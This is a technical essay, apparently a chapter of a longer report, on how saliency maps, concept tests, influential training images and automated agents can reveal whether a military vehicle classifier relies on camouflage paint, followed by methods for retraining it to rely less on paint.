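A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map marked the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour, their shape or both had mattered. Maps for other bird species almost always marked the head or upper body too.

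The two-cue classifier makes the difference precise. Its inputs are named features, so SHAP can attribute part of the log-odds to each. A map of pixels can attribute the total only to the area where both features lie:

| Vehicle, with a correct shape reading | Paint's contribution to "tank" | Shape's contribution to "tank" | Contribution of the vehicle's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green tank | +2.94 | +1.39 | +4.33 |
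| Green truck | +2.94 | −1.39 | +1.56 |

For the green truck, the named features show that paint outweighed contrary evidence from shape. The pixel map shows only that the vehicle supported "tank", although less strongly than before. Smaller patches do not separate paint from shape, because each patch of hull still has both a colour and a place in the vehicle's outline.

Even with named features, the numbers depend on how the software handles correlated features. The figures above come from Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, weight × (value − average value), which assumes that the features are independent. In the training data, however, a green vehicle usually also has a tank's shape. If SHAP accounts for that correlation, paint gets 2.52 and shape gets 1.81 for the green tank. But under the same calculation, shape would get 0.79 even if the classifier used only paint, because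 shape helps predict paint. The version that assumes independence is therefore better for finding out which feature the classifier uses.

An image network has no separate inputs for paint and shape, so isolating the effect of paint takes a repaint test.

Some common ways of scoring saliency maps also fail to distinguish reliance on paint from reliance on shape. In the "pointing game", a map succeeds if its strongest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A classifier that relied entirely on paint could score 100%, since all the paint is inside the box. The deletion test that Petsiuk and colleagues propose removes the most strongly marked pixels first and measures how fast the classifier's score falls. This checks whether the marked area affects the answer, but it removes paint and shape together.

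#### Splitting a map by internal feature

Achtibat and colleagues propose a partial remedy called concept relevance propagation. It extends a method that works backwards through a network, from the output to the pixels, dividing the score among the parts of each layer. The extended version follows one internal channel (a set of units that respond to the same kind of content) at a time and produces a separate map for each. To show what a channel represents, it also finds image patches for which that channel contributed most to a prediction.

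For the flicker, the patches for one important channel were all red, and those for another contained black or brown eyes. The most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the body, which the ordinary map had not revealed. People still have to name each channel by looking at its patches, and the researchers acknowledge that this naming is subjective.

If a vehicle classifier relied on colour, the patches for an important channel might show green surfaces from many kinds of objects. If it relied on shape, they might show wheels or turrets in several colours. The patches should come from a varied collection, because with patches only from a training set in which nearly every turret was green, a channel that responded to turrets could look the same as one that responded to green.

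### Concept tests

A concept test measures how strongly a named property affects a classifier's score for a class. The best-known version is TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a concept can be encoded across the whole image. This makes a concept test better suited to detecting reliance on paint than a map that needs a separate location for each cue.

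To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In some cases, 30 pictures of a concept were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activity of one internal layer, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate them. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, represents "more striped". For each picture of a zebra, the test then measures how the zebra score would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction:

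sensitivity = (gradient of the class score) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. Since any set of pictures produces some direction, the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. The analyst accepts the result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, stripes were consistently the most important.

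If an analyst represents a green blotched camouflage pattern with photographs of tanks, the direction will partly represent tanks. Kim and colleagues found a similar association when they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO" and the top three were pinstripes. To reduce this problem, the examples should show the pattern on several vehicle types and on other objects. A relative test can then compare them with pictures of the same objects in another pattern. The analyst can check the resulting direction by using it to rank a separate set of images. If green trucks rank as high as green tanks, the direction probably represents the paint.

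If the classifier relies on this paint, the score for "tank" should be well above 0.5. But the score depends only on the sign of each effect, not its size. In the worked example, moving towards green or towards a tank's shape raises the log-odds of "tank" for every image, so both concepts score 100%, although paint has about twice the weight. Paint would still score 100% if its weight fell from 2.94 to 0.03. Kim and colleagues note that analysts could use a measure that includes the size of the effect, which would be better here.

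Kim and colleagues found that simple concepts such as colour were easy to identify in every layer they examined, so separating green from tan vehicles by a network's activations is weak evidence that the network relies on paint. The sensitivity calculation is better evidence because it measures how the vehicle score changes as the activations move in the paint direction.

### Influential training images

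Another approach traces a prediction back to the training images that contributed most to it. Retraining the classifier once without each image would be far too slow, so Koh and Liang (2017) estimate the effect in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The influence of a training image on a test prediction is approximately

influence = g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(training)

Here g is the gradient of the loss for one image, which shows how changing each of the model's weights would change that loss. H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applied the method to text, removing an example with positive influence should lower the model's confidence in the prediction, and removing one with negative influence should raise it.

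If developers fit the worked example as a model with two weights, one for paint and one for shape, the influences can be calculated exactly from this formula. Take a tan tank with a correct shape reading, which the classifier calls a truck with 82.6% confidence. Of 1,000 training images:

- 770 have no influence, because their paint and shape reading point to the same type.
- 190 support the wrong answer. They show vehicles in their type's usual paint with a misleading shape reading.
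- 40 oppose the wrong answer, each 4.75 times as strongly as one of the 190 supports it. They are tan tanks and green trucks with a correct shape reading.

The supporting images are weak evidence that the classifier relies on paint. All of them show the usual paint for their type, but so do 95% of the training images. The opposing images are stronger evidence, because all of them belong to the conflict group, which makes up only 5% of the training data. If the classifier ignored paint, only about 5% of the opposing images would come from that group. An analyst should therefore compare how often each pattern appears among the influential images with how often it appears in the training set.

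This method requires the training data and the model's internals, so it suits developers better than buyers. Its mathematical assumptions do not hold for deep networks, although Koh and Liang found that the approximation could still be informative. With video, the most influential images may be near-identical frames from a single recording, so the result could reflect the paint, the background or anything else the frames share.

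### Summaries of many maps

A spurious feature may affect only some images, and few analysts can inspect thousands of saliency maps. One automated approach, spectral relevance analysis, groups similar maps. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) point out that it mainly groups maps by the position of the highlighted regions. If a watermark appears in different corners of different images, the maps that highlight it will probably end up in several groups.

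Hinns and Martens instead use a second model to divide each image into named parts, such as "eyes" or "hooves". They average the saliency within each part and combine the results over many images. To test the method, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding watermarks to some of the zebra pictures. The summary showed that the watermark strongly influenced the network once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25% did. Summarizing saliency maps can therefore reveal a cue before it has much effect on test results.

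The watermark was one of 12 parts that the researchers had named for the second model to find, and it occupied a separate region of the image. Camouflage is harder to isolate because the "hull" and "turret" contain both paint and shape. Dividing the vehicle differently might help, since the middle of a flat side panel shows plenty of paint but little distinctive geometry, while the wheels, gun barrel and outline show more of the vehicle's shape. If the flat panels consistently had the highest average saliency, it would be reasonable to suspect that the classifier relies on paint. Nobody appears to have tested this on camouflaged vehicles.

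In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare maps from three models: the model under examination, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected spurious feature. For each image, they measure how closely the examined model's map matches the map for the suspected feature, after accounting for what both share with the balanced model's map. They then group the images by the areas that contribute to the match.

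To apply this to camouflage, developers would train one model to identify vehicle types, using data in which every pattern is equally common on every type, and another to identify the patterns. But both models could rely on the same parts of the hull, which would leave little difference to detect. Achara and colleagues note a related problem in their medical images, where differences in colour, texture and resolution may be hard to isolate by location. The method also requires labels for each pattern and enough images of unusual combinations to balance the data. With these, developers can already measure accuracy for each combination of type and pattern.

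### Examples with ships and military vehicles

The three published military examples below show how explanations can help when a misleading cue occupies its own part of the image. None of them involves camouflage paint.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario in which an officer on a submarine must decide whether a nearby ship is military. The two organisations trained a classifier on 20 classes of ship and gave it a photograph of a whaling ship. Its top answer was "training ship", which the paper treats as fairly civilian, at 28%, followed by the military class "patrol boat" at 20%. The RISE map for "patrol boat" highlighted the harpoon at the bow, while the map for "training ship" highlighted the rigging. In the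 scenario, the officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon and concludes that the ship is a fishing vessel.

The white paper demonstrates the method on one specially chosen image. Its explanation is plausible, but running the classifier on a copy of the photograph with the harpoon removed would have been a stronger test. The map was useful because an officer can recognise a harpoon as a distinct object. If the classifier had scored the ship as military because of its grey paint, the map would probably have marked the hull, where an officer would expect the evidence to be.

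*PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier for the MSTAR radar images that displays the most important pixels with each answer. It was 99.2% accurate. When it was right, it relied mainly on the vehicle and its radar shadow. It once mistook a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier for a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and the important pixels were scattered across the background. The paper describes the classifier's confidence in this error as high, but its table gives close scores of 46% for BMP-2 and 39% for BTR-70.

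They advise commanders to consider the possible influence of the background when the classifier makes a mistake. In use, nobody knows which answers are mistakes, so commanders would have to use the map to spot them. That could work for errors caused by the background, but an error caused by paint would produce a map centred on the vehicle, as a correct answer does.

Mital and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory, used SHAP to decide how to change the synthetic training images for their infrared detector, which they tested on unfamiliar viewing angles. To make each average map of pixel contributions, they chose 50 test images that the model classified with high confidence and ran 1,000 random masks on each. They counted how often each pixel's contribution exceeded 40% of the highest in its image, and kept the pixels that did so at least half as often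 as the top pixel.

To investigate an error, the researchers compared three average saliency maps from similar viewing angles. In one example, the maps were for correctly identified SUVs, correctly identified BTR-70s, and SUVs mistaken for BTR-70s. The mistaken SUVs had high saliency on the hot front bonnet, which resembled the hot exhaust at the rear of a BTR-70. Correctly identified SUVs had more saliency towards the rear. The researchers made the surface of the synthetic SUV less smooth, so that its main body and rear looked more like the real vehicle. Errors of this kind fell from 57 to 24.

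The detector also confused the hot engine of a ZSU-23-4, a self-propelled anti-aircraft gun, with the BTR-70's exhaust. This time they made the synthetic engine unrealistically dark, so that the model would learn to rely on it less. The scores below are mAP with a required box overlap of 50%, averaged over four training runs:

| Training images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Real only | 90.0 |
| Real and original synthetic | 94.6 |
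| With the SUV change only | 95.7 |
| With the ZSU-23-4 change only | 95.7 |
| With both changes | 96.1 |

Two alternative training methods that give more weight to difficult examples scored 94.4 and 94.5, lower than the changes guided by the maps. These comparisons do not show how much changing the vehicle models without the maps would have helped. Most of the total improvement came from adding the original synthetic images.

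This case is the closest of the three to paint, because surface brightness misled the detector. But the bright areas were in particular places on each vehicle, and the researchers had to compare the maps with the images to work out what it was using. Mital and colleagues note that SHAP shows where a feature is, and that other methods might reveal its nature, such as shape or texture. Their comparison of average maps could still help with camouflage. Developers could compare the average map for tan tanks mistaken for trucks with the one for correctly classified tan trucks, and look for surfaces with high saliency in both.

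### From a suspicion to a confirmed cause

It makes sense to start with maps to form a suspicion, then use a concept test to identify the suspected feature and a repaint test to confirm its effect. The maps should cover correct answers, errors and as many conflict images as possible, with one map for the predicted type and another for the true type. If they highlight the ground, developers should test the background as well. If they highlight the vehicle, the classifier may still rely on its paint, so developers should keep testing. A link between a pattern and a vehicle type in the training data is enough reason to test paint, even without a suspicious map.

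The concept test can then help identify which aspect of the paint influences the classifier. It could be the overall colour, the shape of the blotches or the painted markings. Testing each by repainting would require a separate set of edited images, whereas the concept test needs only a few dozen examples of each, which take less work to collect. Adding a concept for vehicle shape, such as a turret in many colours, provides a basis for comparison.

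If repainting flips answers much more often than the control edits do but the concept test found nothing, the concept examples may have represented the pattern poorly, and the repaint result should carry more weight. The opposite can also happen. On the worked example's clear side views, a repaint flips no answers, yet paint scores 100% in the concept test because it always moves the classifier's score.

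## How well explanations reveal a cue nobody suspected

Concept tests and repaint tests both require someone to suspect a cue first. Counting camouflage patterns by vehicle type can give people reason to suspect camouflage, but a classifier may also rely on something nobody thought to count. To find out whether explanations alert people to such cues, researchers need models that they already know rely on a particular cue. Adebayo and colleagues built such models in 2022 by planting cues in training images.

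### Three measures for a planted cue

The researchers used three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The spurious score confirmed that models trained on these images relied on the cue. Normal models did not use any of the cues.

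They then compared the models' explanations in three ways:

- **Known signal:** how closely a reliant model's explanation of an image with the cue matches an ideal one that marks only the cue. A high score means that someone who already suspects the cue could confirm it.
- **Cause for concern:** how closely the explanations of reliant and normal models match on images without the cue. A high score means that the explanations give no warning.
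- **False alarm:** how closely the two models' explanations match on images with the cue. A high score means that an explanation can suggest reliance where there is none.

For saliency maps, they measured the match with an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. On the hand X-rays, four gradient-based methods scored in these ranges:

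| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps marked a visible tag fairly well but barely located the blur. They also marked the tag for models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the simplest gradient map scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal tag-only map when the model was normal, and 0.71 when the model relied on the tag.

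Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no warning of a tag or stripes that the user did not know about. The cause-for-concern scores alone are not enough to show this, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which means the two models' maps differed. But a user normally has no second model for comparison, and the maps of two normal models may also differ.

Concept tests produced fewer false alarms. For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested both the planted cues and the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect. Testing the cue distinguished models that relied on it from normal models for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. Testing only the parts of the hand did not distinguish them for any of the three cues.

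Influential training images could mislead users in another way. When a test image contained the cue, more of a reliant model's most influential training images contained it too. But more of them also came from the test image's true class, which a user could easily take as a sign that the model was sound.

### The stripes and camouflage

The stripes are the closest of the three cues to a camouflage pattern, but the study gives fewer figures for them. Adebayo and colleagues report that saliency maps performed about the same for the stripes as for the tag. An appendix lists scores of 0.59 to 0.89 for the stripes on hand X-rays. The paper does not define the label on these scores, but they apparently measure similarity to the ideal map. The blur scores 0.49 to 0.92 under the same label, far above its known-signal scores, so the appendix is weak evidence of how well the maps located the stripes.

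The researchers also tried software that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts, which could in principle reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. The software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Camouflage is even harder to detect with saliency maps than the planted stripes. The stripes occupied their own region of the image, whereas a classifier that uses only paint can produce the same map as one that uses only shape. If the ideal map for paint is also the same, all three measures equal 1, and a perfect known-signal score is uninformative because a classifier that ignored paint would get it too. The stripe results are therefore closer to a best case for saliency maps than to an estimate of how the maps would perform on camouflage.

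### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw saliency maps, concept tests, influential training images or only the model's predictions. One group received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

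| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led participants to reject the reliant model. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw concept tests rejected it, and only when the cue was visible. Those who received a warning but no explanation rated the reliant model higher than the normal one.

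Among people who received no warning, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much.

A deployment rating also measures only indirectly whether someone noticed a cue. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may likewise have noticed the cue and not minded it.

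### Information that people may not see

In the main reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the three measures are hard to interpret and cannot compare different types of explanation. To show this, they replaced the saliency maps with pure noise, which scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found scores below 0.005 for unrelated natural images, so the similarity index evidently depends heavily on the images and how it is applied.

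Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the user with a second classifier, which sees an explanation and guesses whether the model behind it relies on the cue:

1. Train 100 models that rely on a planted cue and 100 that do not.
2. Use explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the second classifier.
3. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind.

The explainer divergence score is the share of correct guesses. A score of 0.5 means the second classifier found nothing useful, and the noise maps scored 0.51, as expected.

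They tested real explanation methods on two collections of computer-generated shapes. One of the cues was a vertical stripe near the left edge of the image:

| Explanation | Simple flat shapes | Coloured 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The explanations therefore contained information about the stripe, and some of it was present even when the image had no stripe and belonged to a class that never had one in training. Saliency maps of such images still scored 0.69 for the flat shapes and 1.00 for the 3D ones, but Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps of the 3D shapes that a person could have used.

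These results are compatible with the user study, because the second classifier learned from explanations of 140 models, each labelled as reliant or not, while a person given one vehicle classifier has had no such training. The second classifier had also already learned how reliance on that particular stripe changes an explanation, so the stripe was not unknown in the usual sense. The experiment does not test whether the second classifier would recognise reliance on a different cue. Anyone able to train 100 vehicle classifiers that rely on a particular paint scheme already suspects the paint, and could run a repaint test with much less work.

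### Bold patterns and false alarms

More recent evidence strengthens the concern about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark did not help predict the animal. In the third, no training image had it.

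Only the first group of networks learned the shortcut. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored 92 on test images with the same imbalance but 79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained on balanced images scored about 89 on both sets of test images.

The saliency maps hardly reflected this difference. With five methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training. That distinction explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance, while the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network.

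In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not the network had learned to use it.

Bold stripes on a truck have strong edges and large differences in brightness, so many saliency maps would probably highlight them even if the classifier ignored them. An analyst therefore cannot conclude from highlighted stripes alone that the classifier relies on the paint. Clark and colleagues did not test masking methods such as RISE, which may behave differently.

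This finding is compatible with that of Cardozo and colleagues. Clark and colleagues reduced each map to the average importance of one area, whereas the second classifier could use the entire map. The useful information may lie in details that are lost in the average and that a person would not notice.

### Whether newer methods help people

The user study by Sixt and colleagues is the closest to the camouflage problem, because the planted cue and the object's shape occupied the same pixels. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, built from blocks, that differed in leg position. When the leg position was ambiguous, body colour gave an additional clue, and the network learned to use it. Changing only the colour flipped 7% of its answers.

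The researchers gave 240 people one of three aids and analysed 192 valid responses. Each participant had to say whether five named attributes, including body colour, were relevant to the network:

| Aid | Correct about body colour | Correct about the irrelevant background | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 images sorted by the network's score | 59% | 96% | 81% |
| Images altered to change the network's answer | 82% | 79% | 85% |
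| Automatically discovered concepts | 32% | 19% | 32% |

Participants shown the discovered concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The concepts appeared as highlighted regions, and one participant complained that every image had at least the whole animal highlighted. The altered images helped most with colour, perhaps because they show the change directly, as a repainted pair does. But they also changed the background slightly, which led some participants to call the background relevant.

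Many people missed the colour cue because they expected it to have no exceptions. They saw blue animals of both kinds and concluded that colour could not matter. Someone looking for reliance on paint could make the same mistake after seeing a few tan tanks in the training data, although 95% of the tanks were green.

All the participants had a list of attributes to consider, so the study did not test whether they would have thought of colour themselves. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, February 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its 59 participants saw the decisions of a simulated AI system that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other images that supposedly activated the system in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the system was probably using the background.

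The participants had watched a video warning that too much similarity could mean the system would fail on other images. Even so, 40 rated the system about the same whether the background was repeated or varied, 14 preferred the repeated background and only 5 preferred the varied one. The participants were students and other volunteers, not image analysts, but a row of similar green tanks offered as an explanation for "tank" could easily look reassuring.

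In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to candidate explanations, a test of whether people understand the concepts. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 participants judged how well generated images matched the parts of a picture that a classifier used. Neither task required participants to discover an unsuspected cue.

The larger change since 2022 is that software can now propose cues and test them. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose AI model since surpassed by much stronger ones. The agent suggests a feature a vision model might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and records how the model's scores change. It then writes a conclusion, checks it on new images, and starts again if the new scores do not match the conclusion.

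Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance, including reliance on an object's colour or material. The agent described the models' behaviour better than earlier automated methods. It also found previously unreported reliance in public models, such as a YOLOv8 detector trained for driving that used pedestrian crossings as a cue for pedestrians.

The agent had more trouble with models that used two cues. When a model needed both cues, the agent found both in 80% of cases, but when either one was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after the first. A vehicle classifier that can use either paint or background resembles the second case. The agent's results also depend on how well its image generator can depict the subject, which is a weakness when the subject is a rare military vehicle.

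Newer studies have not overturned the 2022 results on what happens when people look at explanations without already suspecting a particular cue, but there are now better ways to search for an unknown cue. An agent that edits images could suggest cues for a developer to check, although nobody appears to have tried one on camouflaged vehicles.

### Engineers, soldiers and predictable behaviour

If explanations work best for someone with a specific suspicion and time to test it, they may be of little use to soldiers. Wood (2024) argues for this conclusion for different reasons in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. Nobody reads a weapon's explanations if it operates without human oversight, and a soldier who does oversee it has little time to read them in combat. A short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one may be too long or technical to use.

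Wood also warns that explanations can create false confidence. One example, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is a picture of a dog with two nearly identical heatmaps, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute. An army might treat the presence of such maps as a "check box" and put less effort into training the people who use the system.

In Wood's view, soldiers mainly need to predict what a system will do in a given situation. Wood compares them to handlers of military dogs, who cannot look into a dog's mind but learn from long experience when it is reliable and when it is likely to misbehave. Explanations are useful to engineers who design a system or investigate its errors.

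The paint case supports this division of labour. Before deployment, the developers in the worked example have the training images, the labels and the means to repaint vehicles. A table of vehicle types and paint patterns would lead them to suspect that the classifier relies on paint, and a repaint test would show whether it does. A soldier would see only the classifier's answers and perhaps a map that marks the vehicle.

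The comparison with dog handlers also has a weakness in this case, because a dog may behave differently when something is wrong, while this classifier stays almost as confident after the enemy swaps its colours as it was before. Until the enemy repaints, the classifier identifies 95% of vehicles correctly, and a soldier reasonably learns to trust it. The only warnings are its errors on the few tan tanks and green trucks. Someone who checked the true type of 60 vehicles would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, but would see only three on average and might blame them on bad images.

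A soldier's experience with the classifier can therefore have the same fault as the classifier, since both the soldier and the classifier have learned from vehicles in the old paint. That experience can also go out of date whenever developers install a retrained version. Engineers therefore have to test conditions that soldiers have not yet met. They can turn the results into an instruction such as "do not rely on the named type if the vehicle's paint is not on this list", which a soldier can follow without knowing why the classifier fails. This fits Wood's emphasis on predictability.

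The division is not absolute, since the submarine officer in the HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer scenario had time to make use of a saliency map.

### Rules for using explanations

Developers should list the suspected cues before they look at any explanation. For vehicles, the list should include overall colour, blotches or stripes, painted markings, background, season and the source of the images. Developers can draw on the audit of the training data, people who know the vehicles, and an agent like that of Li and colleagues. Each entry should name the vehicle type the classifier is likely to predict from that cue. Writing the list first makes it harder to invent an interpretation afterwards to fit an attractive explanation map.

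The images used must contain the suspected cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing a saliency map on such an image, for the class that the cue favours. To test whether a classifier treats green paint as a sign of a tank, an analyst should make the "tank" map for a green truck, even if the classifier does not call it a tank. The analyst can use the same image to search for influential training images. A concept test needs examples of green paint and should measure how the paint affects the "tank" score. Looking only at tan vehicles could miss the reliance on green paint.

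An analyst can also easily look at many images sorted by the classifier's score. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, this worked about as well overall as the best explanation method. The analyst should look for tendencies and not dismiss a cue because of a few exceptions.

Developers should also compare a classifier's explanations with those of a model known not to use the cue. They can train this reference model on balanced data, as Achara and colleagues do, using repainted images where real ones are missing. They should then confirm with a repaint test that it ignores the paint. If the reference model's maps mark the stripes as strongly as the classifier's maps do, the marks are not evidence that the classifier relies on the stripes.

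Comparing one model trained on the original data with one reference model is not enough, because training the same design twice can produce different explanations. Suppose developers train three models of each kind and rank all six by how much importance they give to the paint. If the training data made no difference, the three models trained on the original data would still take the top three places by chance one time in 20. With five models of each kind, those trained on the original data would take the top five places by chance one time in 252.

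Finally, developers can check whether people can see the difference by showing a colleague pairs of maps, one from each kind of model in random order, and asking which model relies on paint. With 20 pairs, guessing would give about 10 correct answers, and 15 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If the colleague does no better than guessing, the maps may still contain information, but they should not influence the decision to deploy the classifier.

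## Retraining a classifier so that it relies less on paint

If a repaint test shows that a classifier relies on camouflage, developers can change its training data, change how much each image counts in training, or alter the trained network directly. Most of these corrections are meant to remove the correlation between paint and vehicle type from the training data. They differ mainly in how many images of unusual paint and vehicle combinations, such as tan tanks, developers must already have.

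### Collecting the missing combinations

The most direct correction is to collect more real images of the rare combinations of vehicle and paint. The worked example has 475 green tanks, 475 tan trucks, 25 tan tanks and 25 green trucks, so developers would need 450 more tan tanks and 450 more green trucks to make the four groups equal. They could instead discard images until every group had 25, but that would throw away 90% of the data.

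Having equal numbers of each vehicle type is not enough to keep a classifier from relying on paint. The example has 500 tanks and 500 trucks, and paint alone still predicts the type correctly 95% of the time.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 18 vehicle types and 10 patterns, 16 images of each combination come to 2,880 images. Some vehicles may never have carried some patterns. Developers will usually have to make some of the images artificially.

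### Adding varied or random paint

Rendering and image editing can both produce images of vehicles in paint schemes that nobody has photographed. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) notes that rendering 3D models gives developers explicit control over pose, camera, background and lighting, so they can create images that fill particular gaps in the training data. They can vary the paint in the same way.

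*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more extreme version called domain randomisation, which varies texture, lighting, background and pose so widely that real images should fall within the range. Several studies in the review found that increasing variation helped more than increasing realism. The unrealistically dark engine that Mital and colleagues gave a synthetic anti-aircraft gun worked on a similar principle. Adding even a few real images to a synthetic set can improve a detector substantially, and Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the real images may correct shortcuts the detector learned from flaws in the synthetic ones.

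The choice of paint matters as much as the number of images. Suppose repainted copies make up 25% of the training set in the worked example:

- With random paint on the copies, paint still follows the old rule in 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50% = 83.75% of images. That is more reliable than the shape reading, at 80%, so the best classifier still follows paint when the two disagree.
- With each copy in the opposite colour to its original, the share is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 5% = 72.5%, and the best classifier follows shape.

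Paint gives no information about the label when opposite-colour copies make up half the training set. Developers should aim for that balance because networks can give an easy cue more weight than its predictive value justifies.

Editing only the rare combinations would create a new shortcut. Nearly all the edited tan vehicles would be tanks and nearly all the unedited ones would be trucks, so the classifier could tell them apart by traces of editing. Also repainting some vehicles in their usual pattern avoids this.

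Simpler methods change the colours of a whole image. This can break a link between vehicle type and colour, but it leaves blotches and stripes in place. One method in the review splits an image into amplitude, which relates mostly to appearance, and phase, which captures structure. It then mixes in amplitudes from other images and keeps the original phase. The borders of camouflage blotches are also part of the structure, so the pattern might remain recognisable.

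### Giving more weight to the conflict group

Developers with no new images can give the existing conflict images more weight in training. In the worked example, counting each one k times in the loss reduces paint's contribution to the odds from 19 to 19/k. Once k exceeds 4.75, the classifier follows shape whenever shape and paint disagree, and at k = 19 paint has no influence.

At that weight, the 50 images carry half the total weight. By a standard formula for unequal weights, the 1,000 images then provide about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. A large network can also memorise the 50 images and go on using paint for the rest. Delzer and Bender saw this in most of the networks they trained on sets with very few conflict images. The networks classified those images perfectly in training but often failed on new ones of the same kind.

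Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts how much each group of images counts during training, giving more weight to groups on which the network has had high losses. It needs a pattern label for every image and strong limits on the size of the network's parameters. Without those limits, the network can memorise a group's images, after which their loss is low and extra weight changes little.

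### Retraining only the last layer

Another option is to keep all the earlier layers of the network and train a new last layer on a small balanced set. This assumes that the earlier layers already extract shape and that the original last layer gives paint too much weight. If the earlier layers don't extract shape well, the new last layer will have little shape information to use.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that the method helps even when the new set is as unbalanced as the original. They used two image and two text datasets, and varied the size of the rare groups from 5% of the common ones (about the ratio in the worked example) to 100%. Retraining the last layer helped significantly only when the new set was better balanced than the original. They attributed the earlier successes mostly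 to hidden balancing, such as a formula that gives more weight to examples the first model got wrong.

The balance of the new set therefore matters more than the choice of layer. Van Woerden and colleagues trained the last layer of a CLIP model on vehicles, and the model became more fragile under masks, so last-layer training is not enough on its own. It is useful when developers have only a few hundred images of repainted vehicles, because they can use those images where they have the most effect. They should keep those images out of the first round of training.

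### Removing the paint concept

A concept test finds a direction, v, in a network's internal activity that represents a property such as green paint. Developers can then remove that property from every image. If h is the activity of a layer, r is its average for images without the paint, and v has length 1, the corrected activity is

h′ = h − (v · h)v + (v · r)v

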